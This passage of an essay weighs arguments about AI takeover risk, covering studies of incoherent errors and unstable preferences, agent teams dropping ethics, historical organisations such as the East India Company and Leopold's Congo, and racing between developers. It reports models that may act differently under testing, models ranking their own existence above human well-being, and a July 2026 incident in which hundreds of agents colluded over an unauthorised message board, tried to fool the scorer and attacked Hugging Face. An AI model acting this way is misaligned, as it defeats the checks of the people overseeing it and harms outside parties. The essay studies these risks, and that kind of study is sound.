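Model B is twice as incoherent as Model A by this measure, but has a quarter of the total error and a twelfth of the systematic error. Most people would rather use Model B and would trust it with more important work.

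That trust could make Model B more dangerous than Model A. Suppose Model A orders stock for a shop, Model B runs a country's electricity grid, and the harm each does is its error multiplied by the stakes. Model B does more harm overall if its stakes are more than four times as high as Model A's. If they are more than 12 times as high, Model B's consistent mistakes also do more harm than Model A's.

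Consistent mistakes also add up faster than random ones. Suppose Model B makes 100 decisions and its random errors are independent. Each decision has a bias of √0.01 = 0.1 in the same direction, so the biases add up to 10. The random errors partly cancel, so their typical total is √(100 × 0.04) = 2. The squares of these totals are 100 and 4, so error-incoherence falls from 80% for each decision to 4/104, or about 4%, for the combined result.

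A model that answers millions of customers separately is in roughly this position. A single long task is different, because each step builds on the one before and one mistake can ruin the rest. Incoherence therefore protects better against a takeover that depends on one long plan than against a gradual loss of human influence through many small decisions biased in the same direction.

Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post about the study after the criticism. They now refer more carefully to incoherence in a model's errors, and acknowledge that both bias and variance fall as models improve.

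Bias is also an unreliable sign of misalignment. A model that always gets the same physics question wrong may simply have learned something false. The smallest models in the bowl experiment failed because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different goal. This kind of bias shrinks as models grow, but that is weak evidence about whether larger models will have the wrong goals.

Inconsistent behaviour can also be useful. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably because it helps her win. The study mostly avoided counting this kind of inconsistency as error because its questions had definite right answers, but a struggle for power is more like poker, where being unpredictable can help.

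The most serious objection is that a deceptive model might behave well during testing and pursue a different goal later. Critics complained that the study in effect ruled out such models by assumption. One possible defence is that a deceptive model would keep causing the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. But the bias would be measured only if the test caught that outcome. Until then, the model's only visible errors would be ordinary mistakes, so it might score as highly incoherent and seem harmless. This is a practical concern because models such as OpenAI's Astra can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

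Even so, the study is some evidence about current models. A system that was very good at planning but had a wrong goal should fail in consistent ways, because it would be able to steer towards that goal. If failures on hard tasks are mostly scattered, current models probably do not work like that yet. The study is only weak evidence about later systems, because the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier and none could have overpowered anybody.

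### Do AI systems have consistent preferences?

A system can be inconsistent from one attempt to the next and still have stable preferences, just as a clumsy archer can aim at the same target every time. The argument that an AI system would try to control every resource it could depends more on stable preferences than on consistency between attempts.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that AI models' preferences become more consistent as the models grow. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in a different order to reduce the effect of wording.

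They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced one less than 1% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to describe each model's choices with a utility function that allows for some randomness. Every outcome has an average score *μ* and a spread *σ*, and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

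*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)],

where Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability using the normal distribution. These scores fitted the choices of larger models better. Some of the values they revealed were alarming, including cases in which models put their own existence above human well-being.

Other tests have found less consistent preferences. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found that several models, including GPT-4o, favoured tradition over conformity 70% of the time and conformity over stimulation 80% of the time, but were evenly split between tradition and stimulation. If a single scale governed all three choices and each value had the same spread, the formula above would predict a preference for tradition over stimulation about 91% of the time.

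Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. For example, someone who prefers a holiday to a bicycle should also prefer a better holiday to the same bicycle. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had an AI model write seven versions of each, from worst to best. After discarding unclear cases, they had 100 of these "ladders".

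They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, asking about each pair 20 times. A model passed if, against every alternative, it chose each better version at least as often as any worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest)** | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 54.1% | 74.3% |
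| **GPT-5.4 (largest)** | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less consistent than the middle one. The benefit of reasoning can be reconciled with Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning goes with more incoherent errors. They also found that giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them. The inconsistency was worst in attempts that happened to run long, perhaps because the model had lost track of the problem.

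The pass rates are hard to interpret on their own. The standard is harsh, since a model fails if it makes one small reversal anywhere on a ladder, but a model that always picked the alternative would pass without showing any sensible preference. AI models also made many of the judgements about what counted as an improvement, so a model with unusual but consistent values could look incoherent.

A model's preferences also change with its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task. The models' broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed, but their exact trade-offs did. For example, the number of lives in one region that a model treated as equal to one life in another depended on what it was writing. The median shift in these exchange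 rates was a factor of 2.47.

In a related test, the models ranked countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. The task affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 most and the small Llama-3.1-8B least, so the more capable model was less stable. This may show only that capable models are better at imitating different kinds of writer. Such a model could still have stable preferences of its own, just as a speechwriter who works for two rival politicians can have firm opinions.

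A model's stated values may not match its behaviour either. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research that found substantial differences between models' stated preferences and the ones their choices revealed.

Together, these results suggest that current models have preferences that are far from random but depend too much on the situation to fit a single utility function. This incoherence weakens the case for expecting today's models to grab every resource they can, but it also makes them harder to trust, because it can undermine good goals as easily as bad ones. Ajayi and colleagues point out that nobody can rely on an agent if its choices in one situation do not predict its choices in another. A model might put human life first in every test and then fail to do so in a situation that nobody thought to test.

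### Teams that lose sight of the rules

An organisation can be incoherent because its members pursue conflicting goals, and AI agents increasingly work in teams. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents running the same model, using 12 tasks designed so that the most profitable answer was likely to be unethical.

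In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy, advising clients on problems based on real US enforcement cases. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted to grow, and the bank in the real case had grown by discriminating against some borrowers. In the other two, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

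With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the researchers measured ethics against the rules Anthropic publishes for Claude. People who rated a sample of the proposals gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 out of 1 for ethics, compared with 0.72 for the single agents'. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference in the researchers' main measure.

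Transcripts suggested two causes. First, managers divided the work, so an agent assigned only financial projections rarely considered whether the whole plan was ethical. Second, when other agents did raise concerns, their colleagues often ignored them and stopped emailing them, whereas open refusal spread among Milgram's participants.

Review by other agents did not help much. In one case, an agent planned to test the news program in a way that favoured misinformation, and asked another agent to approve the plan. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the plan without mentioning the conflict.

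Company departments that work against each other usually waste effort. The AI teams failed to keep their parts consistent with the rules, but they became better at making money, which an unscrupulous client would consider an improvement. Incoherence therefore does not always weaken a group, because the group may lose the part that restrained it.

The problem varies between models. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethical gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but it was as large as before in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-Mini often failed to follow the instructions for working in a team. Better training can evidently help a team keep to its rules, but a developer cannot assume that it has without testing the team itself.

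### Would copies conspire?

Shen and colleagues told their agents to work together, but an AI takeover might require systems to cooperate without permission and without people noticing. Copies of one model have an advantage here, because they come from the same training and may have the same goals.

Sceptics reply that coordination is difficult, especially in secret. Many military coups fail because the plotters cannot rely on one another, and a general willing to betray his government may also betray his fellow plotters. An AI system could partly avoid this problem by predicting what it would do in another copy's place. But if a model's preferences depend on its situation, as Trhlik and colleagues found, two copies with different jobs may prefer different things. It is also unclear whether training AI systems to be more cooperative would make people safer, since the systems might cooperate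 with one another against their users.

An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what went wrong. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

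Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way, so agents began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

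Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, they realised that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

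Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent became a kind of manager, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

The agents were far from perfectly coordinated. They duplicated one another's work and sometimes came into conflict. The attack lost momentum when many agents, including its main coordinators, reached the end of their runs and the information they had found proved of little use. Still, Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

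The agents organised themselves within hours and kept going for days, which is a serious problem for the view that AI systems will find unauthorised cooperation too difficult. Their behaviour is weaker evidence that they would conspire against humanity. They were trying to pass a test, and when they discussed hiding their actions, they were usually trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations, which may explain why they helped so readily. The investigators also relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and warned that this may have made the group seem more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

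The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had found their answers in the permitted way. Hundreds of them therefore spent days trying to get round this nonexistent check, and broke into another company's systems in the process. This is hard to classify in the Hot Mess study's terms, because the agents pursued a shared goal consistently enough to do real damage, but the whole effort was based on a mistake they all made.

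## Do rivals, law and shared interests explain the record better?

The world around organisations may restrain them more than their human staffing, limited intelligence or incoherence does. Other powers can fight back, courts can punish leaders, governments keep the worst weapons out of private hands, and destroying humanity would rarely help an organisation get what it wants. If these restraints explain the record, defenders of the case for AI risk have to explain why the same restraints would not work on AI systems.

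### Rivals, courts and weapons

Arbital places corporations in a strongly multipolar world, where several actors of similar power hold one another in check. A company that tried to take over would face other companies of its own size, larger alliances of companies, governments, public opinion, and trading partners it needs. All of these are made up of people who think as fast as its own staff and are at least as clever. Even a rival that cares only about its own power has a reason to resist.

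The law also threatens directors and managers personally, since courts can punish them as well as their companies. In 2015 an American court sentenced Stewart Parnell, the head of a peanut company, to 28 years in prison for knowingly shipping contaminated food. Nine people had died. But such severe punishment is unusual. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, Warren Anderson, the chairman of the plant's American parent company, left India on bail and never stood trial.

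Liability also works worst for the largest harms. A company cannot pay more than it owns, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage to other people is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. Liability could not be enforced after human extinction, because no courts would remain.

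Since 2004, a United Nations Security Council resolution has required every country to outlaw private ownership of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Companies still do much of the work on American nuclear weapons. A Honeywell subsidiary, for example, runs one of the main laboratories, but the government owns the weapons and decides whether to use them. This explains well why no company has started a nuclear war, but it cannot explain the restraint of nuclear-armed governments.

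### When is a takeover worth attempting?

Grace doubts that many goals give anyone a good reason to take over the universe. She would like some good romance, for example, and ruling the universe might help a little, but taking it over is far too difficult and expensive to be worth considering. Whether a takeover is the best way to achieve a goal depends on whether the benefits justify the difficulty and expense, and for human goals they almost never do.

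A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let *V* be the value to someone of carrying on peacefully, *W* the value of a successful takeover, and *L* the value of a failed one. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worthwhile only when

*p* > (*V* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

The next table applies this to three imaginary cases.

| Who is deciding | *V* | *W* | *L* | Chance of success needed |
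|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who would gain a lot from ruling | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| Directors who would gain as much but risk prison | 100 | 1,000 | −500 | 40% |
| Owners who would gain little from ruling | 100 | 110 | 0 | 91% |

Most companies are probably closest to the last row. A supermarket chain would gain little by overthrowing the government, and rivals and police make its chance of success tiny. Because several restraints apply at once, it is hard to say how much each contributes.

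Organisations may also not look far enough ahead for world domination to be worth pursuing, since people often plan years ahead but rarely a century. Grace points out that someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Defenders of the AI case reply that a short planning horizon would not restrain a system that could take over within a year, because a takeover could then be worthwhile even for a goal that spans only a few years.

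### A company with its own army

If outside restraints matter, organisations should behave much worse where those restraints are weak. The East India Company is a useful test because its surroundings changed while it remained a profit-seeking company with human staff.

In the seventeenth century the East India Company was a minor power in South Asia that repeatedly lost battles, according to *The Hybrid Military Establishment of the East India Company in South Asia* (Roy, 2011). It went to war with the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, lost, and had to pay a fine and ask the emperor's pardon. By the middle of the eighteenth century, power had passed from the emperor to regional rulers, and no single opponent was as strong as the old empire.

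The Company had also become much stronger, and rivalry between Britain and France had helped to create the army it used to conquer other people. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* says the Company's forces began as a handful of guards at trading posts and started to grow in the 1740s, when that rivalry spread to India. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 Company troops defeated nearly 40,000 opponents. A year later the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

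One estimate puts the Company's army at more than 150,000 soldiers in 1805, most of them Indian, and the National Army Museum gives 250,000 for the early nineteenth century. India still had several strong states, but the Company dealt with them one at a time. According to Pemble's *Resources and Techniques in the Second Maratha War*, it had subdued Bengal, the Carnatic, Mysore, Oudh and Hyderabad before it fought the Marathas, its last great rival at the time, in 1803. By the mid-1850s it governed two-thirds of the subcontinent.

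Its rivals could probably have stopped it if they had joined forces early enough. Instead, some of them helped it against the others. A multipolar world restrains an ambitious organisation only if the other powers recognise the danger and unite against it.

The law also did little to restrain the Company at first. The British government left it largely alone while it was profitable, and customs duties on its imports once supplied a tenth of the government's revenue. Estimates of the deaths in the Bengal famine range from one million to ten million, and the Environment & Society Portal attributes the famine's scale partly to British economic and administrative policies. Parliament later impeached Warren Hastings, the Company's former governor-general, for corruption and other crimes, but acquitted him.

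In 1809, more than 90% of the white officers in the Company's southern territories mutinied, mainly to defend their own allowances and status rather than the people they ruled.

Parliament gradually tightened its control over the Company and ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813. It removed the Company from government only in 1858, after a huge uprising that began among the Company's Indian soldiers. By then, 93 years had passed since the Company gained Bengal's taxes. Yet the Company did not use its army to resist Parliament, because it depended on Britain, the one power that could abolish it, for its charter, officers and shareholders.

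### Leopold's Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as a personal possession from 1885 to 1908. Companies did much of the state's work, but it was not itself a company. Leopold answered to no parliament in ruling it, whereas in Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who could do little without his ministers.

Demand for rubber tyres made the Congo profitable in the 1890s. Leopold's government claimed almost all the land and gave large areas to private companies, which could use nearly any method to collect rubber. In one company's territory, the usual quota was three to four kilograms of dried rubber per man every fortnight. Soldiers and armed guards burned whole villages and killed people who refused to collect rubber.

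Leopold's army, the Force Publique, had more than 19,000 men by the late 1890s, mostly Africans under European officers. To stop their soldiers from wasting ammunition, some officers made them bring back, for each bullet used, the hand of the person it had killed. Soldiers also cut off the hands of living people. The rule was a way of controlling staff, and it made the violence worse.

Nobody knows how many people died. Estimates of the fall in population run from 1.2 million to 10 million, and there was no proper census before Leopold's rule to compare with later figures. Disease was the main direct cause of death, but forced labour, hunger and flight spread it. Fewer children were also born. Historians disagree about whether to call the atrocities genocide.

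Leopold needed the Congolese alive to collect rubber, but his companies still worked people to death and destroyed the villages they relied on. An organisation that gains nothing from killing everybody can still profit from exploiting a population faster than it can recover, especially if the organisation expects to make its money quickly and leave.

His goals also overlapped with those of investors, who wanted profits, and customers in Europe and America, who wanted tyres. Grace is probably right that such overlap leads people to accept powerful organisations, but it gives little protection to those who are neither customers nor owners. Rivalry between the great powers did not protect the Congolese either. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, the powers recognised Leopold's claim partly because his territory would separate British from French possessions.

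Outsiders eventually stopped Leopold. Edmund Morel, who worked for a shipping company, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition. His campaign helped to force Leopold to hand the territory to the Belgian government, which ended many of the worst practices. Leopold never stood trial, and Belgium granted him 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices.

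Like other organisations of their time, the Free State and the East India Company employed people, relied on human intelligence and had internal conflicts. None of these features prevented vast harm, so none of them can be what usually keeps organisations from committing atrocities. The contrast between Leopold's power in Belgium and in the Congo suggests that outside restraints make a large difference. The comparison is imperfect, because racism also made Europeans more willing to tolerate atrocities in Africa. Companies in the French Congo copied Leopold's system even though France had an elected parliament.

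These cases are much weaker evidence about extinction than about permanent rule, because neither organisation wanted to kill everyone or could have done so. A stronger outside power ended each organisation's rule, but only after decades of harm. If a government controlled the whole world, there would be no outside power to end its rule.

### Would rivals and markets restrain AI?

Some people who doubt the case for AI risk expect similar restraints to work on AI systems. People own nearly all property, so an AI system might get more of what it wants by working for them than by fighting them. People could also use some AI systems to watch and restrain others.

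AI systems without wages, property or legal rights might gain power slowly, as Grace expects, but they would also have little to lose by attempting a takeover. By the earlier calculation, if a system values peaceful work at only 5, a successful takeover at 1,000 and failure at 0, an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.5%. Paying AI systems or granting them some rights might make them more willing to cooperate, but it would also give them resources they could use against people.

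Courts cannot imprison an AI system, but its developer can switch it off or retrain it. The threat of shutdown or retraining works only on a system that cares about its future and expects to be caught. Grace notes that incentives stop most evil people from doing anything too terrible, but suspects that incentives would restrain a smaller range of characters among advanced AI systems.

Rivals might also fail to restrain an AI. In Arbital's view, a superintelligence could gain such a large advantage that it would no longer need to bargain with anyone. If one AI project were two months ahead of the next and its system thought a hundred times as fast as a person, the system could do more than 16 years of human-speed thinking before its rival caught up. Factories and experiments would still slow it down, but institutions that take years to pass a law or decide a court case would have little chance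 to respond.

Defenders of the case for AI risk argue that whether markets and law can restrain AI depends on how quickly it improves. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI outgrows human institutions too quickly for them to adapt, and an 80% chance that markets and law restrain it if it doesn't. The overall chance that they restrain it is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and it would be only 70% even if they always worked in the slower case. One sceptic who thought a jump within six months was unlikely still worried that society might be unable to adapt even with several years of warning.

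If AI develops more slowly, much depends on whether AI systems will keep one another in check. They might collude instead, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. One proposal is to have two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's lies. Nobody yet knows whether this would work when both systems are far more capable than the judge.

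A balance among AI systems might also leave people out. Rival AI systems could stop any one of them from taking over and still divide the world among themselves, much as the European powers decided the future of the Congo without consulting the Congolese. People would need to keep enough power of their own that the AI systems had to take them into account.

The sceptics also reply that large companies and governments already outwit individuals fairly often, yet most people are better off in a modern economy than they would have been in the Stone Age. Perhaps life among cleverer AI systems would continue this trend. Defenders answer that the trend could reverse. Companies aim at things such as sales, which usually go along with serving people well. If AI systems pursued sales much more effectively, they might find harmful ways to increase them.

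### Competition as the danger

Competition, treated so far as a protection, can also drive people to give up control. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines a "production web", a network of automated companies that nobody can stop.

The scenario begins with software that helps managers make better decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly their whole job, and companies that do not use it fall behind. Soon largely automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing are trading mainly with one another. They stop using banks because waiting for people slows them down, and regulators can no longer follow the money. The companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so it is hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Under American competition law, for example, the main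 test has been whether a company's conduct hurts consumers.

By the time people realise that the companies do not serve their long-term interests, everybody depends on the companies for basic needs. They then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, none of which machines need as people do.

This resembles the ascended economy and gradual disempowerment, but Critch also argues that it would be hard to prevent, because if one company were stopped or one AI system corrected, another would take its place. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In one version of his story the software replaces managers first, and in another it starts with engineers. In a third, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated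 companies and grow rich, and stricter countries have to relax their rules or lose influence.

One objection is that competition alone does not explain why the companies turn against their owners. A company whose AI systems faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully, join the same network and be just as efficient. It would spend its profits on what the shareholders wanted, which presumably includes keeping enough oxygen in the air to breathe. If so, the catastrophe comes from misaligned AI, and competition only makes people adopt it sooner.

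The objection is a good one, but faithful companies can still ruin something they share. Suppose each of 100 companies can earn an extra $2 million by polluting a river, and each company's pollution does $100 million of damage, spread equally among the owners of all 100. Each company's owners gain $2 million from its pollution and lose only $1 million from it, but if every company pollutes, each company's owners lose $98 million overall. Honest AI advisers would foresee this and recommend an agreement to stop. The companies might not be able to enforce one, though, and people who owned no shares might have no say in it.

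Some defenders of the AI case expect competition among human-run companies to do its damage more slowly than AI improves, and they may well be right. This is less clear for Critch's companies, because how fast they made decisions and built factories would depend partly on the AI.

### Racing against other developers

In 2026, people at AI companies cited their rivals both as a reason to keep going and as a reason to coordinate. Amodei made the first argument when he rejected a full pause, and the employees who signed July's statement made the second.

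The sensible response depends on what the developers want. The next table uses invented numbers to show how much one developer values each combination of choices.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows down** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 5 if it most wants to win, 3 if it most wants safety | 2 |

A developer that most wants to win will race whatever its rival does, because racing gets it 5 rather than 4 if the rival slows down, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. If the rival also most wants to win, both race and get 2, although both would have preferred to slow down together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which a penalty of more than 2 for racing would solve but good intentions will not.

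A developer that most wants safety will slow down if it trusts its rival enough. Suppose slowing down is worth 4 to the developer if its rival also slows down and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 3 if the rival slows down and 2 if it races. The developer should then slow down if the chance that its rival will do the same is more than two-thirds. Outside inspectors could provide that confidence, but trust gets harder with more rivals. If there are four, acting independently, and any one of them can spoil the arrangement by racing, each must be more than 90% likely to slow down.

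Having more competitors can therefore make it harder for one company to dominate but also make an accident more likely. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found something similar in a 2016 model of a race to build powerful AI, in which teams could go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger could increase with more teams, more hostility between them, or better information about one another's progress. The last finding counts against the hope that openness will calm the race.

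Competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. Critch mentions research on industries in which companies have competed to be safer. Airlines have a strong reason to avoid crashes, because passengers notice them and can choose another airline. AI developers have a similar reason to avoid failures that customers can see and trace to a particular company. They have much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that would harm everyone, not only their customers.
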